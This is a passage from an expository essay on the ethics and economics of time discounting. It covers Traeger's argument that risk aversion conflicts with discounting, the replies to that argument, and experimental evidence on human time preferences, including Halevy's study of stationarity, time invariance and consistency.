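Such an agent may still give the future less weight because it is uncertain. With λ = 0.1, a sure 10 is worth 10, an even chance of 5 or 15 is worth 8.8, and an even chance of 0 or 20 is worth 5.7. If uncertainty grows like this from one date to the next, the agent acts as if it gave expected rewards the weights 1, 0.88 and 0.57. Unlike ordinary discount factors, these weights rise if the agent can make the future less uncertain. Traeger expects this to favour policies that limit climate change. The choice of discount rate has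 large effects in this area, and he cites William Nordhaus, who traced the Stern Review's high estimate of the social cost of carbon, about ten times his own, to its low discount rate.

A defender of discounting can reject any of the premises. Someone who is indifferent to risk about the total satisfies both requirements with any γ. Traeger calls this position knife-edge, because the slightest aversion to such risk restores the conflict. Someone else may hold that it can be rational to care when uncertainty resolves. Faria da Costa argues that the passage of time makes hope possible, and that utility can depend on this without violating dynamic consistency. This reply is plausible for a person deciding for herself, but less so for a government, which would be spending public money on useless information.

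The argument also relies on a finite horizon, because Koopmans's postulates imply impatience when the horizon is infinite. Traeger replies that nobody can plan for an infinite future, and that the horizon should end where one can no longer foresee how one's actions change the probabilities. If two plans continue identically after that point, leaving out the continuation does not affect their ranking. He admits that the question is harder for actions such as starting a war, whose effects have no obvious end. His theorem shows that several attractive requirements are incompatible with discounting, but someone who is more certain of discounting can reasonably give up timing indifference instead.

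### What people do

The discounted sum describes human behaviour poorly. In their 2002 review, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue concluded that it "has little empirical support". They discuss evidence that people discount small amounts more steeply than large ones, and gains more steeply than losses. *Myopic Separability* credits Prelec and Loewenstein (1991) with a very strong case against additivity over time in particular.

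The best-known finding is that impatience falls with delay. For example, many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Such answers, given on one day, violate only stationarity. Researchers often take them as a sign that people will change their plans, but inferring this time inconsistency requires assuming time invariance.

Halevy tested all three properties with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. The students chose between $100 now and amounts between $99 and $110 a week later, and between $100 in four weeks and similar amounts in five weeks. Four weeks later, they repeated the first set of choices. They also made the same choices with a tenth of the money. Because the students came to weekly classes anyway, collecting a later payment took no extra effort. Halevy compared the delayed amounts at which each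 student began to prefer waiting in each set of choices.

In the main experiment, a coin toss determined whether the earlier or the later decision about weeks four and five counted, so a student might have given the same answer twice to reduce risk. A second experiment, with a gap of five weeks, removed this incentive by paying for the later decision only. The results for the $100 lists were similar:

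| Properties satisfied | Main experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 (35%) | 22 (37%) |
| Only time invariance | 12 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
| Only stationarity | 25 (21%) | 12 (20%) |
| Only time consistency | 15 (13%) | 3 (5%) |
| None | 24 (21%) | 16 (27%) |
| Total | 117 | 59 |

In the main experiment, 48% of the students were time-consistent, or 60% if one ignores differences of a single line in the lists. An experiment that tested only stationarity would have misclassified 40 of the 117 students, 25 of them as consistent and 15 as inconsistent. Of the 61 inconsistent students, 37 became more impatient as the payments approached, a share not significantly different from half.

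Some of these choices are easy to justify. A student who does not trust the experimenter at first may want the money now, but be willing to wait another week once it is clear that the payments arrive. This violates stationarity but involves no change of plan. Other students may have been short of cash on one of the days. Of the 25 students who chose every immediate payment in one of the two $100 lists, only 4 were time-invariant.

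Payments of money may also be a poor measure of preferences about consumption or effort. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found that people were inconsistent on average when they scheduled work but not when they scheduled payments. Halevy suspects the study's design caused this difference, because people made their first decisions about work in a laboratory and the later ones online.

Pitis observes that people regularly violate standards of rationality that they might accept on reflection, so a poor fit to behaviour does not refute a normative theory. But some people seem to view their own inconsistency as a problem, because they choose to restrict their later choices. Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan found that 35% of people offered a pay scheme that committed them in advance accepted it, and Giné, Karlan and Zinman found that 11% took up savings accounts designed to help them stop smoking.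 People show no similar wish to stop caring about variety, habits or things to look forward to. Caring about these violates additivity but does not make anyone abandon a plan.
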